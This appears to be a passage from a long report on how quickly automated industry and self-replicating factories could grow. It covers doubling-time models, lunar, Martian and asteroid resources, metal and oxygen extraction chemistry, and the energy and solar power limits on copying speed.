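| Number of steps | No failures caught | 90% of failures caught | 99% of failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 66% | 96% |
| 300 | 0.0005% | 29% | 88% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0% | 1.6% | 66% |

A robot that often fails can therefore still complete a long assembly if it notices almost every failure. The formula assumes that a failed attempt does no damage. That is reasonable for a dropped bracket, which the robot can pick up again, but a stripped thread or a speck of dirt in a bearing may ruin the part or go unnoticed until the final test. Retrying also takes time, and the robots are already slow. An unattended factory needs inspection that catches rare, hidden faults as much as it needs better robot hands.

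### How fast automated industry could double

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that once AI and robots can do all the work in industry, production on Earth could double about every year. In their scenario, AI first directs human workers, which raises output before many robots exist. Robots then replace the workers, and robots and factories together build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this system could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology and all mental work automated.

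Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to fall after that, because manufacturers get better with experience. In many industries, the cost per unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles, a pattern called Wright's law. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would then take about four and a half years instead of ten. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for doubling times of a week and the natural resources that would limit growth.

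*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar first figure by a different method. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for example, includes the electricity, ore and machining used to make it. Other tables record the machines and buildings each industry owns. Binder replaces workers with robots and chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together, using a method from John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine on paper.

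The basic relation is simple. If K is the value of all machines and buildings, and I is the value of new ones added each year after replacing those that wear out, the doubling time in years is

T = 0.693 × K / I

To double in one year, industry must add capital at a yearly rate of about 69 per cent of its existing stock. The present economy adds far less, partly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces and partly because extra factories would have no workers. Binder's automated economy can build its own workers and reinvest nearly all its output.

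The estimate changes with the assumptions:

- With construction delays included, output still doubles in well under two years.
- If the economy reinvests only half its output, it doubles every 20 months.
- Without fossil fuels, the doubling time is closer to two years.
- If robots and chips cost ten times as much, the growth rate hardly changes, because they are a small part of total output.

The calculation uses American production methods from 2017, which companies designed around human workers, and includes no new technology. Binder therefore thinks the real growth rate would probably be higher, although the calculation also leaves out the rising cost of raw materials as easily mined deposits run out.

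The most important assumption is that AI can do all the work people now do in industry, at a competitive cost. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the 1940s. That is plausible, but the robots also have to be fast and durable. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot working at a quarter of human speed would take nearly six months, or longer if its hands kept breaking.

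### Bottlenecks, equipment and skill

No fully automated economy exists yet, so building one would start with a few robots and today's factories. In Binder's separate model of this transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production reaches tens of millions a year within a few years. The yearly doubling therefore applies after people have built an automated industry, not in the first years after capable AI arrives.

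Denain and Rivière are more cautious about those first years. They suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, when capable robots become available, and that ordinary human staff run the expansion. Building factories would take up much of 2028. By the end of 2030, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think anything above 15 million would require unusually good luck, especially with reducers. In past emergencies such as the Second World War, surges in demand typically made yearly growth factors 1.4 to 2.2 times larger. Their estimates leave out robots that help build robots, which would speed up growth in later years.

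The two estimates are more compatible than they look. Going from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to between 5 and 10 million in 2030 means doubling about every seven months, faster than the economy Binder describes. But a small industry can grow that fast by buying steel, chips and electricity from larger ones. Once robots make up a big share of all production, their suppliers have to grow at the same rate, and power stations and mines take longer to build than robots.

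Another objection is that a few jobs may be hard to automate and hold up all the others. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. This reply works well for jobs that most people can learn quickly, but it is weaker if the remaining task is tuning a chip-making machine, because millions of former assembly workers can't replace a few thousand specialists.

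Such specialists have tacit skill, or know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. They use it to recognise a fault from a sound or to adjust a process that no longer gives good results. Written instructions are not enough to replace this experience. When Figure ran more robots for longer, it found failures it had not seen with a smaller fleet, and an AI that had read every manual would still have had to discover them.

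AI systems may be able to learn such skills by practising, as people do, and then share what they learn. The creator of the robot tests described in Scientific American had expected inserting a key to require a sense of touch, but robots learned it from cameras and more demonstrations. In Project Fetch, an experienced roboticist wrote a program that retrieved the ball after both Claude and the inexperienced volunteers had failed, and Ilie and colleagues think Claude could do the same with more time and better tools. Unlike these tasks, some industrial processes require tests that can each take weeks and ruin expensive material. How fast AI systems learn those processes depends on how many machines they can practise on as well as on the AI itself, and the machines have to come from the same industry that is being expanded.

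## Raw materials on the Moon, Mars and asteroids

A robot factory on Earth buys its metals, plastics and acids from other industries. On the Moon, Mars or an asteroid, a factory would have to make them from local rock, ice or air. The Moon has plenty of oxygen, silicon, aluminium and iron but very little carbon, hydrogen, chlorine or copper. Mars and the carbon-rich asteroids could supply many of these scarce elements, though no single place is rich in everything a robot contains.

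The table gives shares by mass, with "ppm" for parts per million.

| Element | Typical uses | Lunar highland soil | Lunar mare soil | Martian soil | Carbon-rich asteroid | Metallic asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | Rocket propellant | 45% | 42% | 43% | About 45% | Very little |
| Silicon | Solar cells, chips, glass | 21% | 20% | 20% | 11% | Very little |
| Aluminium | Wiring, frames | 14% | 7% | 5% | 1% | Under 0.01% |
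| Iron | Steel, motor cores | 4% | 12% | 15% | 19% | About 90% |
| Titanium | Light, strong alloys | 0.3% | 5% | 0.7% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Nickel | Magnets, alloys | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 1% | Mostly 5–12% |
| Copper | Wiring, motor coils | About 10 ppm | About 10 ppm | Uncertain | 130 ppm | 100–200 ppm |
| Carbon | Plastics, steel, reagents | 124 ppm | 124 ppm | Low | 4.6% | Usually under 0.2% |
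| Nitrogen | Acids, ceramics | 81 ppm | 81 ppm | Low | 0.24% | Very little |
| Hydrogen | Plastics, reagents | 46 ppm | 46 ppm | 0.2% | 1% | Very little |
| Chlorine | Acids, molten salts | 30 ppm | 30 ppm | 0.7% | 100–700 ppm | Very little |

The highlands are the Moon's pale, ancient crust, and the maria are dark plains of lava. The table's figures for their main elements come from soil returned by Apollo 16 for the highlands and Apollo 11 for the maria. The lunar figures for carbon, nitrogen, hydrogen and chlorine are averages over several landing sites, taken from *Lunar Resources* (Crawford, 2014). Most of the carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen came from the solar wind, a stream of particles from the Sun that has struck the surface for billions of years. All the samples used for those averages came from low latitudes on the near side, so soil near the poles may differ.

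The Martian column uses measurements of wind-blown soil from NASA's Curiosity rover. Mars also has an atmosphere that is about 95 per cent carbon dioxide and 3 per cent nitrogen by volume. The atmosphere is so thin that a factory would have to take in about 190,000 cubic metres to get one tonne of carbon, but it is available everywhere and needs no digging.

The best evidence on carbon-rich asteroids is the roughly 120 grams of material that NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought back from the asteroid Bennu in 2023. The sample's carbon content is about 370 times that of lunar soil. In January 2025, a team led by Tim McCoy of the Smithsonian Institution reported that the sample contains salts, including sodium chloride, that formed as salty water evaporated inside Bennu's parent body. Another team, led by Daniel Glavin of NASA, found ammonia and nitrogen-rich organic compounds. The table's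 figures for metals and chlorine come from meteorites that closely resemble Bennu.

Nobody has sampled a metallic asteroid, so the last column relies on iron meteorites. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) describes the asteroid Psyche as a source of 10¹⁶ tonnes of nickel-rich steel, which would be a little under half of its mass. That is plausible but uncertain, because Psyche is only about half as dense as iron and must also contain a lot of rock or empty space. A NASA spacecraft is due to arrive there in 2029.

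Metzger (2016) argues in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* that the Moon and near-Earth asteroids together have all the raw resources an industrial supply chain needs. This is a reasonable claim about which elements exist there, but a factory also has to collect useful amounts of each one.

### Why a common element can still be hard to get

Earth's crust contains roughly 30 to 60 parts per million of copper, only a few times as much as lunar soil. But mining companies look for ore with around 6,000 parts per million, which formed where hot water dissolved copper from a large volume of rock and deposited it in a small one. Rain concentrated aluminium by washing other elements out of tropical soils, leaving bauxite, the usual aluminium ore.

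Crawford points out that neither hot water nor living things can have formed ores on the Moon. Most lunar aluminium is in anorthite, a strongly bonded mineral made of calcium, aluminium, silicon and oxygen. Earth has enormous amounts of similar minerals, but aluminium producers largely ignore them because bauxite is cheaper to process.

The Moon may have some ores. As molten rock cools, different minerals crystallise at different times and can settle into layers, and Crawford cites geologists who think such deposits could be as large as similar ones on Earth. Some lava flows contain more than 25 per cent ilmenite, a mineral of iron, titanium and oxygen. One region of the near side is rich in rare earth elements, which the strongest magnets require, though even its richest material would count as low-grade ore on Earth. Magnetic patches on the far side could be the remains of a metallic asteroid.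 Only exploration on the ground can show whether these places are worth mining.

Mars is more promising because it had both volcanoes and liquid water. Curiosity has found sandstones with hundreds of parts per million of copper, which suggests that hot water once concentrated the metal somewhere nearby.

Without an ore, the amount of soil a factory has to process depends on the element's abundance and on the share it manages to recover:

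tonnes of soil per tonne of element = 1,000,000 / (abundance in ppm × recovery)

Lunar soils collected by the Apollo missions contain from a few to a few tens of parts per million of copper. At 10 parts per million, a factory that recovered all the copper would need 100,000 tonnes of soil to produce one tonne. Perfect recovery is unrealistic, and nobody has a process for extracting copper that is spread so thinly. If the factory recovered half the copper, it would need 200,000 tonnes of soil, enough to cover about eight football pitches to a depth of two metres. Large copper mines on Earth move that much rock in a day, but they use fleets of trucks that weigh hundreds of tonnes each.

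Crawford gives the average carbon content of lunar soil as 124 parts per million, so extracting a tonne of carbon would take about 8,100 tonnes of soil if all the carbon were recovered. Heating the soil releases most of its trapped gases, so 70 per cent is a plausible recovery rate, which raises the requirement to about 11,500 tonnes. Because the carbon content varies from place to place, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8,500 to 18,000 tonnes. At the same recovery rate, material like that of the asteroid Bennu would yield a tonne of carbon from about 31 tonnes.

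Designers can avoid some of this work by choosing different materials. Half a tonne of aluminium wire carries current as well as a tonne of copper wire, though it is thicker. Lunar highland soil contains that much aluminium in every 3.5 tonnes, but it takes 100,000 tonnes of soil to supply the copper. Aluminium is harder to separate from its mineral, but no plausible difference in processing could outweigh needing nearly 30,000 times less soil.

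### Extracting metals and oxygen from rock

Molten regolith electrolysis uses electricity to split rock into metal and oxygen. The regolith has to be at roughly 1,300 to 1,700°C, hot enough to melt. Two electrodes pass a current through the melt, and oxygen bubbles off at one while metal collects at the other. Iron separates most easily, silicon needs a higher voltage, and aluminium, magnesium and calcium need an even higher one.

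The method works on almost any lunar soil and needs no added chemicals. *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024) describes a comparison of three plant designs for the lunar south pole. The most efficient design used this method to make an alloy of iron and silicon. NASA aims to produce 10 tonnes of oxygen a year on the Moon, and about 23 tonnes of soil contain that much. But the melt corrodes containers and electrodes, and the metals tend to come out as mixtures that need further refining.

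Hydrogen can remove oxygen from ilmenite at a lower temperature, between 700 and 1,000°C:

FeTiO₃ + H₂ → Fe + TiO₂ + H₂O

An electric current then splits the water into oxygen, which the factory keeps, and hydrogen, which it reuses. The reaction with hydrogen also leaves iron mixed with titanium dioxide. The process is practical only in the titanium-rich maria, and it leaves most of the soil unprocessed. If ilmenite makes up 10 per cent of the soil, each tonne of soil yields about 37 kilograms of iron and 10 kilograms of oxygen, only 2.5 per cent of the oxygen the soil contains.

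Carbon reacts with more kinds of rock, including the silicates that make up most of the Moon. At about 1,650°C it removes the oxygen bound to silicon in anorthite, producing carbon monoxide, silicon, calcium oxide and aluminium oxide. To recover the carbon, the plant reacts the carbon monoxide with hydrogen to make methane and water, splits the water into hydrogen and oxygen, and returns the methane to the furnace.

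A small amount of lunar iron is already in metallic form, much of it from meteorites. Magnets could in principle pull it out, but the usable part is only about 0.3 per cent of the soil, or 5 kilograms per cubic metre, and most grains are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. That cubic metre might also yield 300 grams of nickel. Metal is more plentiful on stony asteroids. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) proposes crushing the rock, collecting the metal grains with magnets and using some of them to 3D-print parts.

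The carbonyl process separates the metals in an alloy. Carbon monoxide reacts with each metal to form a gas, and heating the gas releases the metal. Nickel reacts at 55°C and ordinary pressure, cobalt at 150°C and 35 times that pressure, and iron at 175°C and 100 times that pressure (Ellery, 2025, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*). Because the conditions differ, the process can produce very pure metals. It doesn't work on metals bound to oxygen in rock.

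All these methods need a lot of energy. Shubov notes that nobody has yet developed the most energy-efficient ways to smelt lunar and Martian ores.

### Ice and trapped gases

Some craters near the lunar poles never receive sunlight, and their floors can be colder than −230°C. In 2009 NASA crashed a rocket stage into one of them, Cabeus. Using measurements from a spacecraft that followed it, scientists estimated that the soil there was 5.6 ± 2.9 per cent water ice. At that concentration, the soil has about 136 times as much hydrogen as ordinary lunar soil. Crawford calculates that if all the permanently shadowed ground were as rich, its top metre would hold 2.9 billion tonnes of water, but that is a big assumption because the measurements come from one crater.

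To extract the ice, a machine would warm the soil under a cover, catch the vapor on a cold surface and purify it. Metzger expects polar ice to contain carbon and nitrogen compounds too, which could make it a better source of both than sunlit soil. But the machine would have to dig in darkness, in cold that makes many metals and lubricants fail, and it would need a power source other than local sunlight.

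Carbon-rich asteroids hold most of their water inside clay minerals, and releasing it takes more heat. In Jensen's design, mirrors and lenses focus sunlight on the crushed rock, and the plant cools the escaping gases in stages. At ordinary pressure, water condenses at 100°C, carbon dioxide freezes at −78°C, and nitrogen turns liquid at −196°C, so each stage collects a different substance.

### What a 1 per cent loss does

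Hydrogen, carbon, chlorine and fluorine can serve as reagents, substances that take part in chemical processing without ending up in the product. A plant on Earth can buy more when it loses some, but all four elements are scarce on the Moon, so a factory there would have to recover nearly all of what it uses.

If a factory loses a fraction x of its stock in each cycle and doesn't replace it, the amount left after n cycles is

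S = S₀ × (1 − x)ⁿ

If a factory loses 1 per cent of its stock each cycle, half is gone after 69 cycles. At one cycle a day, less than 3 per cent is left after a year.

How serious this is depends on how much reagent the process needs and how rare the reagent is. The next table assumes 1 per cent of the reagent is lost with each use. The last column shows how much average lunar soil would be needed to replace the loss, given Crawford's abundances and perfect recovery.

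| Process | Reagent used per tonne of product | Lost at 1% | Soil needed to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen from ilmenite with hydrogen | 126 kg of hydrogen | 1.3 kg | 27 tonnes |
| Oxygen from rock with carbon | 750 kg of carbon | 7.5 kg | 60 tonnes |
| Iron by the carbonyl process | 1,080 kg of carbon | 11 kg | 87 tonnes |
| Oxygen from anorthite with fluorine | 2,380 kg of fluorine | 24 kg | 340 tonnes |
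| Aluminium from anorthite with hydrochloric acid | 5,260 kg of chlorine | 53 kg | 1,750 tonnes |

The last row shows the most serious problem. About 7 tonnes of highland soil contain one tonne of aluminium, but replacing the chlorine lost in extracting it would take the chlorine from 250 times as much soil. A factory using this process would have to cut its chlorine losses far below 1 per cent, import chlorine, or find a richer source. Martian soil contains over 200 times as much chlorine as lunar soil, so the same loss would be a minor problem on Mars.

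Molten regolith electrolysis avoids the problem because it uses no reagents. But the metals it produces are less pure, and most of the methods that could refine them need reagents.

### Ellery's lunar chemistry

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has worked out the most detailed recent scheme for supplying a self-replicating machine on the Moon. It is a network of chemical processes in which the waste from one becomes the raw material for another. He designs the machines around common minerals and avoids rare elements even where they would work better.

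Motors would therefore have aluminium wiring and magnets made of aluminium, nickel and cobalt instead of neodymium. Porcelain would replace plastic as an electrical insulator, and talc would replace some oils as a lubricant. Where plastic is needed, Ellery prefers silicones, partly because they withstand heat and radiation. Common silicone also contains less carbon than polyethylene, about 32 per cent by mass compared with 86 per cent, so making a tonne of it takes the carbon from about 2,600 tonnes of lunar soil instead of 6,900.

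Aluminium shows how the network operates:

1. Hydrochloric acid dissolves crushed anorthite and leaves solid silica, which is useful for glass.
2. The plant heats the dissolved aluminium chloride to about 100°C. This gives aluminium hydroxide and returns three quarters of the acid.
3. Further heating at 400°C turns the hydroxide into aluminium oxide.
4. An electric current removes the oxygen in a bath of molten calcium chloride, which leaves the metal.

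The first step, in balanced form, is

CaAl₂Si₂O₈ + 8HCl → CaCl₂ + 2AlCl₃ + 2SiO₂ + 4H₂O

The remaining quarter of the chlorine is in the calcium chloride. Some of the calcium chloride can top up the bath in step 4, but the factory would soon have far more than it needs. Ellery proposes recovering the acid by reacting calcium chloride with water at 380 to 500°C and at least 230 times Earth's atmospheric pressure. Without this recovery, the factory would use up 1.3 tonnes of chlorine for every tonne of aluminium.

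Ellery claims that adding asteroid material to the Moon's resources "permits full physical closure of the self-replication cycle", with nothing supplied from Earth. The asteroid metal would come from meteorites in lunar craters or from asteroids that machines steer to the Moon and land gently. Ellery prefers the Moon as a base because asteroids have almost no gravity to hold loose material in place and different types of asteroid follow different orbits.

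An earlier description of the same scheme, in Ellery's *Are There Biomimetic Lessons from Genetic Regulatory Networks* (2021), already includes meteoritic iron, nickel and cobalt but still relies on sodium chloride from Earth for chlorine. Ellery argues that the salt is recycled rather than consumed, but acknowledges that small losses from the molten bath use up some of the imported chlorine.

Each copy of a self-replicating factory needs its own stock of chlorine, so doubling the number of factories doubles the chlorine in use, even if recycling is perfect. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, Ellery states the general condition that a self-replicating system must be able to produce more than its own structure. This condition ought to apply to reagents as well.

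Each copy of Ellery's 20-tonne factory module would need roughly 1.1 tonnes of salt, assuming that half the module is aluminium, that the parent produces it in daily batches over a year, and that 1 per cent of the chlorine is lost per batch. Each batch needs 144 kilograms of chlorine, and the year's losses add 526 kilograms, for a total of 670 kilograms of chlorine. Cutting the loss to 0.1 per cent would reduce the salt needed to about 320 kilograms, and with no loss it would still be about 240 kilograms.

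These shipments start small but double with each generation. To get the 670 kilograms locally, the factory would need to extract all the chlorine from about 22,000 tonnes of lunar soil. The salts in the Bennu sample suggest a better source, since 1,000 to 7,000 tonnes of similar asteroid material might contain enough. Full closure is therefore possible in principle, but it would require large amounts of carbon-rich asteroid material as well as the metal that Ellery emphasises.

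Tungsten would be harder to obtain. Ellery's recipe for tool steel contains 9 to 18 per cent tungsten, which would come from meteorites. Iron meteorites typically contain about one part per million of tungsten, so 100 kilograms of the steel would require the tungsten from at least 9,000 tonnes of metal. Ellery refers to inclusions richer in tungsten, but a factory would first have to find enough of them. A design that used a different hard material, such as aluminium oxide, would be easier to supply.

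The network also uses sulphuric acid and a potassium compound, but Ellery (2021) warns in *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* that sulphur and potassium may be hard to extract from lunar resources.

The reactions are mostly established chemistry, and the scheme is good evidence that a machine could do without many rare elements. The evidence for full closure is much weaker. The reactions show where each substance could come from, but to pass the NASA team's 1980 test, the factory must also make enough of each one, fast enough. To show that it can, Ellery would have to add up the flow of every element through the network, including losses, and compare the total with what the machines can dig up.

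### What people have extracted so far

The only successful demonstration of turning local raw materials into a useful product on another world took place on Mars. MOXIE, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover, filtered and compressed the Martian air, heated it to about 800°C and split the carbon dioxide into oxygen and carbon monoxide. In 16 runs between 2021 and 2023 it made 122 grams of oxygen. Its best rate was 12 grams an hour, at a purity of at least 98 per cent.

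At that rate, MOXIE would make 105 kilograms of oxygen in a year of continuous running, so matching NASA's lunar goal of 10 tonnes would take about 95 such instruments. It worked in different seasons and at different times of day, good evidence that the method is reliable. MOXIE released the carbon monoxide, but a factory could keep it for the carbonyl process or as a source of carbon. Air is the easiest raw material in this section to use, though, and the experiment provides little evidence about digging and melting rock.

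Results on extracting materials from rock have so far come from Earth. Blue Origin, the American rocket company, announced in 2023 that it had made solar cells and wire from simulated lunar soil. Its Blue Alchemist process uses molten regolith electrolysis to produce iron, silicon and aluminium, then purifies the silicon for the cells and uses the leftover material to make their protective glass. In September 2025 the company said that the design had passed a major engineering review and that it planned an automated test in simulated lunar conditions in 2026.

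Blue Origin's cells are the closest anyone has come to turning lunar-type soil into a working energy source, which matters for self-replication because a growing factory needs more power. But Blue Origin made them with equipment from Earth. To produce all its own equipment, the factory would also have to make the reactor, its electrodes and the machines that process the silicon.

Tomaswick (2026), in *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing*, reports that NASA and Lunar Resources, a Houston start-up, presented results in July 2026 on the first mass production of oxygen from simulated lunar soil by molten regolith electrolysis. Ellery and colleagues have also used simulated lunar highland soil to study extracting silica, aluminium oxide and aluminium.

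Recent attempts to measure the Moon's ice have failed or been delayed. In March 2025 a commercial lander carrying a NASA drill came to rest on its side in the south polar region, and the drill could not collect any soil. China's Chang'e-7 mission was going to search for water ice next (ABC News, *China abruptly postpones ambitious Chang'e-7 lunar mission launch*, 2026). In August 2026, however, the Chinese space agency announced that the probe did not meet the conditions for launch and would miss that year's window (Xinhua, *China's Chang'e-7 launch will not proceed in planned window this year*, 2026). Plans for mining polar ice therefore still depend heavily on data from the 2009 impact at Cabeus.

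## Energy and waste heat as limits on the speed of copying

A factory that makes machines from rock can't grow faster than its power supply allows. Every new kilogram of machinery takes energy to mine, refine, shape and assemble, and the factory has to collect that energy with the machinery it already has. Nearly all of the energy then turns into heat, which the factory must get rid of, and most worlds have no air or water to carry it away.

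### The shortest possible doubling time

Let e be the energy cost per kilogram of machine, in joules. Let p be the surplus power that each kilogram of factory supplies, in watts (joules per second), averaged over day and night. "Surplus" means the power left after the factory has run its heaters, computers and anything else that doesn't contribute to making a copy. A factory of mass M has p × M joules to spend each second, so it grows at the rate

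dM/dt = (p / e) × M

The mass therefore grows exponentially, and the shortest possible doubling time is

T = 0.693 × e / p

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 500 megajoules (million joules, MJ) per kilogram, a factory with 17 watts of surplus power per kilogram doubles in about 8 months. With 1 watt per kilogram, doubling takes about 11 years.

The doubling time depends most on the energy needed, e, and the power available, p. Halving e or doubling p halves the doubling time, but neither value is well known for a factory off Earth.

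Wear also slows growth, especially for a factory with little power. If parts last L years on average and the factory replaces them from raw rock, the growth rate falls from p/e to p/e − 1/L. With parts that last ten years, the 17-watt factory slows only slightly, to a doubling time of 8.5 months. The 1-watt factory needs 16 years to produce its own mass, so its parts would wear out faster than it could replace them, and it would shrink. Recycling would reduce the effect of wear, because melting down worn parts takes less energy than extracting new metal.

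The formula also assumes that each new part starts contributing immediately. If a copy can't do anything until it is complete, copying takes e/p, which is 44 per cent longer.

Energy limits the speed of copying only if the machines can work fast enough to use it. Shubov estimates that shaping and assembly equipment could make its own mass in products in about 12 to 20 days, much less than 8 months. Some 3D printers are far slower. One 600-kilogram metal printer he lists makes 1 to 5 cubic centimetres an hour, so it would need at least a year and a half to print its own mass in steel. In a factory that relied on such printers, printing speed would limit copying before energy did.

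### What a kilogram of machine costs in energy

The 1980 NASA study provides a check on the 500 MJ figure. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) describes a 100-tonne seed factory that uses a nominal 1.7 megawatts, or 17 watts per kilogram, and makes another 100 tonnes in one working year. Running at 1.7 megawatts for a year takes 54 million MJ, or about 540 MJ per kilogram produced.

That agreement offers limited reassurance, because the NASA team called its numbers "only crude estimates" and gave a power range of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The energy needed could therefore be anywhere from about 150 to 3,600 MJ per kilogram. Chemical processing accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the power at the low end of the range and 96 per cent at the high end, so most of the uncertainty is in how much energy it takes to extract pure materials from soil.

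The energy needed to produce materials on Earth varies greatly by material. The aluminium figure below is Shubov's, for simple electrolysis, and the others are rough values for present industry.

| Material | Energy per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Steel, from ore | 20–25 MJ |
| Aluminium | 80 MJ |
| Silicon for solar cells | Several hundred MJ |
| Finished computer chips | Tens of thousands of MJ |

Suppose a kilogram of machine contains 550 grams of steel, 300 grams of aluminium, 50 grams of solar-cell silicon, 1 gram of chips, and glass and ceramics for the rest. Producing these materials would take about 90 MJ, assuming 400 MJ per kilogram for the silicon and 30,000 MJ per kilogram for the chips. The gram of chips would account for a third of the total, so bringing chips from Earth would save energy as well as the machinery needed to make them.

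The NASA figure is six times higher. Shaping and assembly explain some of the difference, but lunar soil is also a much poorer raw material than the ores used on Earth. Heating and melting a kilogram of soil takes roughly 2 MJ. Highland soil is 4 per cent iron, so a factory that melted it only for the iron would use 50 MJ per kilogram of iron on melting alone, twice the total energy needed to make a kilogram of steel on Earth. A factory that also used the aluminium, silicon and oxygen would spread that energy over more products.

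Scarce elements take far more energy to extract. At the 70 per cent recovery rate used earlier, a kilogram of carbon requires about 11,500 kilograms of average lunar soil, and heating that much soil to 900°C takes around 10,000 MJ. If carbon made up just 1 per cent of a machine's mass, it would add 100 MJ to the energy needed for each kilogram of machine. The factory would need less power if it used hot soil to warm the next batch or heated the soil directly with mirrors, but a design that avoids scarce elements saves both power and digging.

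### Sunlight, distance and the lunar night

Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. The table below applies this to a factory like NASA's. Its solar panels supply 17 watts per kilogram of factory in full sunlight at Earth's distance, and it needs 500 MJ to build each kilogram of a copy.

| Place | Sunlight compared with Earth's distance | Time in sunlight | Average power per kilogram | Shortest doubling time |
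|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space near Earth's distance | 100% | Nearly all | 17 W | 8 months |
| Moon, away from the poles | 100% | Half | 8.5 W | 16 months |
| Surface of Mars | 43% | Half | 3.7 W | 3 years |
| Open space in the main asteroid belt | 14% | Nearly all | 2.3 W | 5 years |
| Open space at Jupiter's distance | 4% | Nearly all | 0.6 W | 17 years |

Thin mirrors could partly make up for the greater distance from the Sun. In the asteroid belt, a solar panel would need about seven times its own area of mirror to receive as much light as it would near Earth. Because a mirror can be much lighter than a panel, five years is probably too pessimistic for a well-designed factory there.

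Mirrors help less on Mars. The three-year figure does not account for dust. Dust storms can block sunlight for months, according to Jspace News' *NASA seeks industry partners for a Moon nuclear reactor* (2026). A 2018 storm ended the mission of NASA's solar-powered Opportunity rover. A factory could stop work during a storm but would still have to keep its electronics warm.

Night on the Moon lasts about 14 Earth days. The NASA team considered several ways to store power but did not explore them in depth. In its basic design, the factory stops work at night, so one working year takes two calendar years, according to *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, an appendix to the study. The factory would therefore need two calendar years to copy itself, rather than the stated one.

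Running through the lunar night on stored energy would take a very large mass of batteries. Sacramento L5 Society's *On the use of solar power* (2015) puts the night at about 355 hours, so a steady load of 1 megawatt uses 355 megawatt-hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, a good figure for a complete lithium-ion battery, that takes about 1,800 tonnes of batteries. The NASA factory's 1.7 megawatts would take 3,000 tonnes, thirty times the factory's mass.

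Hydrogen and oxygen store more energy per kilogram. A fuel cell combines them into water at night, and the factory splits the water again by day. If the cell turns 55 per cent of the chemical energy into electricity, supplying 1 megawatt through the night takes about 175 tonnes of the two gases, plus tanks and equipment. The water for the first charge could come from 3,100 tonnes of polar soil, if the soil is as icy as the 2009 measurements at Cabeus suggest.

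The NASA study also proposed burning aluminium, magnesium or calcium with oxygen to run generators at night. Aluminium releases 31 MJ per kilogram when it burns, and a generator might turn 30 per cent of that into electricity. Making the aluminium again would take 80 MJ, so the factory would get back only about 12 per cent of the energy it put in.

Storage doesn't make an energy-limited factory grow faster, because the panels collect the same amount of sunlight whether the factory uses the power immediately or saves half of it for later. To run at full power day and night, the factory would need at least twice as many panels in addition to the storage. Storage makes more sense for small loads that can't stop, such as computers, heaters and perhaps a furnace whose molten contents would otherwise solidify.

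Another solution is to collect sunlight elsewhere on the Moon. Some ridges near the south pole are in sunlight for most of the year, though they offer little room. *A plan to power a lunar colony solely through solar energy* (2022) describes a proposal by Jeffrey Gordon of Ben-Gurion University for continuous solar power without storage. Cables would link solar arrays all the way around the Moon at one latitude, so that some arrays were always in daylight. Near a pole the ring could be fairly short, about 380 kilometres at 88 degrees latitude. A single aluminium conductor of that length, with a cross-section of one square centimetre, would have a mass of about 100 tonnes, as much as the whole NASA seed. Such a ring would be too large for a first factory to build, but feasible after a few doublings.

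*Power on the Moon using ISRU*, a paper from Ellery's university on power from local resources, mentions mirrors in lunar orbit that would reflect sunlight onto the dark side. The mirrors would solve the same problem without cables, but the factory would have to launch them or get them from Earth.

### Solar panels that a factory could make

Solar panels suit a growing factory because it can add them one at a time. In the NASA design, they form a roof over the whole factory, held up by wires and thin columns. The roof provides about 150 watts per square metre, so supplying 1.7 megawatts takes 11,300 square metres, a circle 120 metres across. The roof, cables and transformers together have a mass of 22 tonnes, more than a fifth of the seed's mass.

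A complete solar power system on the Moon could also be light, supplying about 130 watts per kilogram in sunlight, compared with roughly 5 for a small reactor. Panels made on the Moon would probably be heavier and less efficient. Blue Origin has made a working cell from simulated lunar soil, but Space Settlement Progress' *Modeling an ISRU-based energy storage system for sustainable lunar electricity production* notes that the company did not say in its announcement how the cell's efficiency compares with the roughly 21 per cent of good commercial cells. Radiation also wears cells out, and one severe solar storm can permanently reduce the output of ordinary silicon cells by 20 to 25 per cent.

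Shubov doubts that an early lunar base could make solar cells, since they require semiconductor layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. He would bring the cells from Earth and cover them with lunar glass. This is a good compromise because the cells are the lightest part of a panel. He cites bare cells from 1989 that produced 1,700 watts per kilogram, so one tonne would supply all 1.7 megawatts for a 100-tonne factory. Each copy of the factory would need another tonne of cells from Earth, but that is only 1 per cent of the copy's mass.

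### Reactors from Earth and from lunar rock

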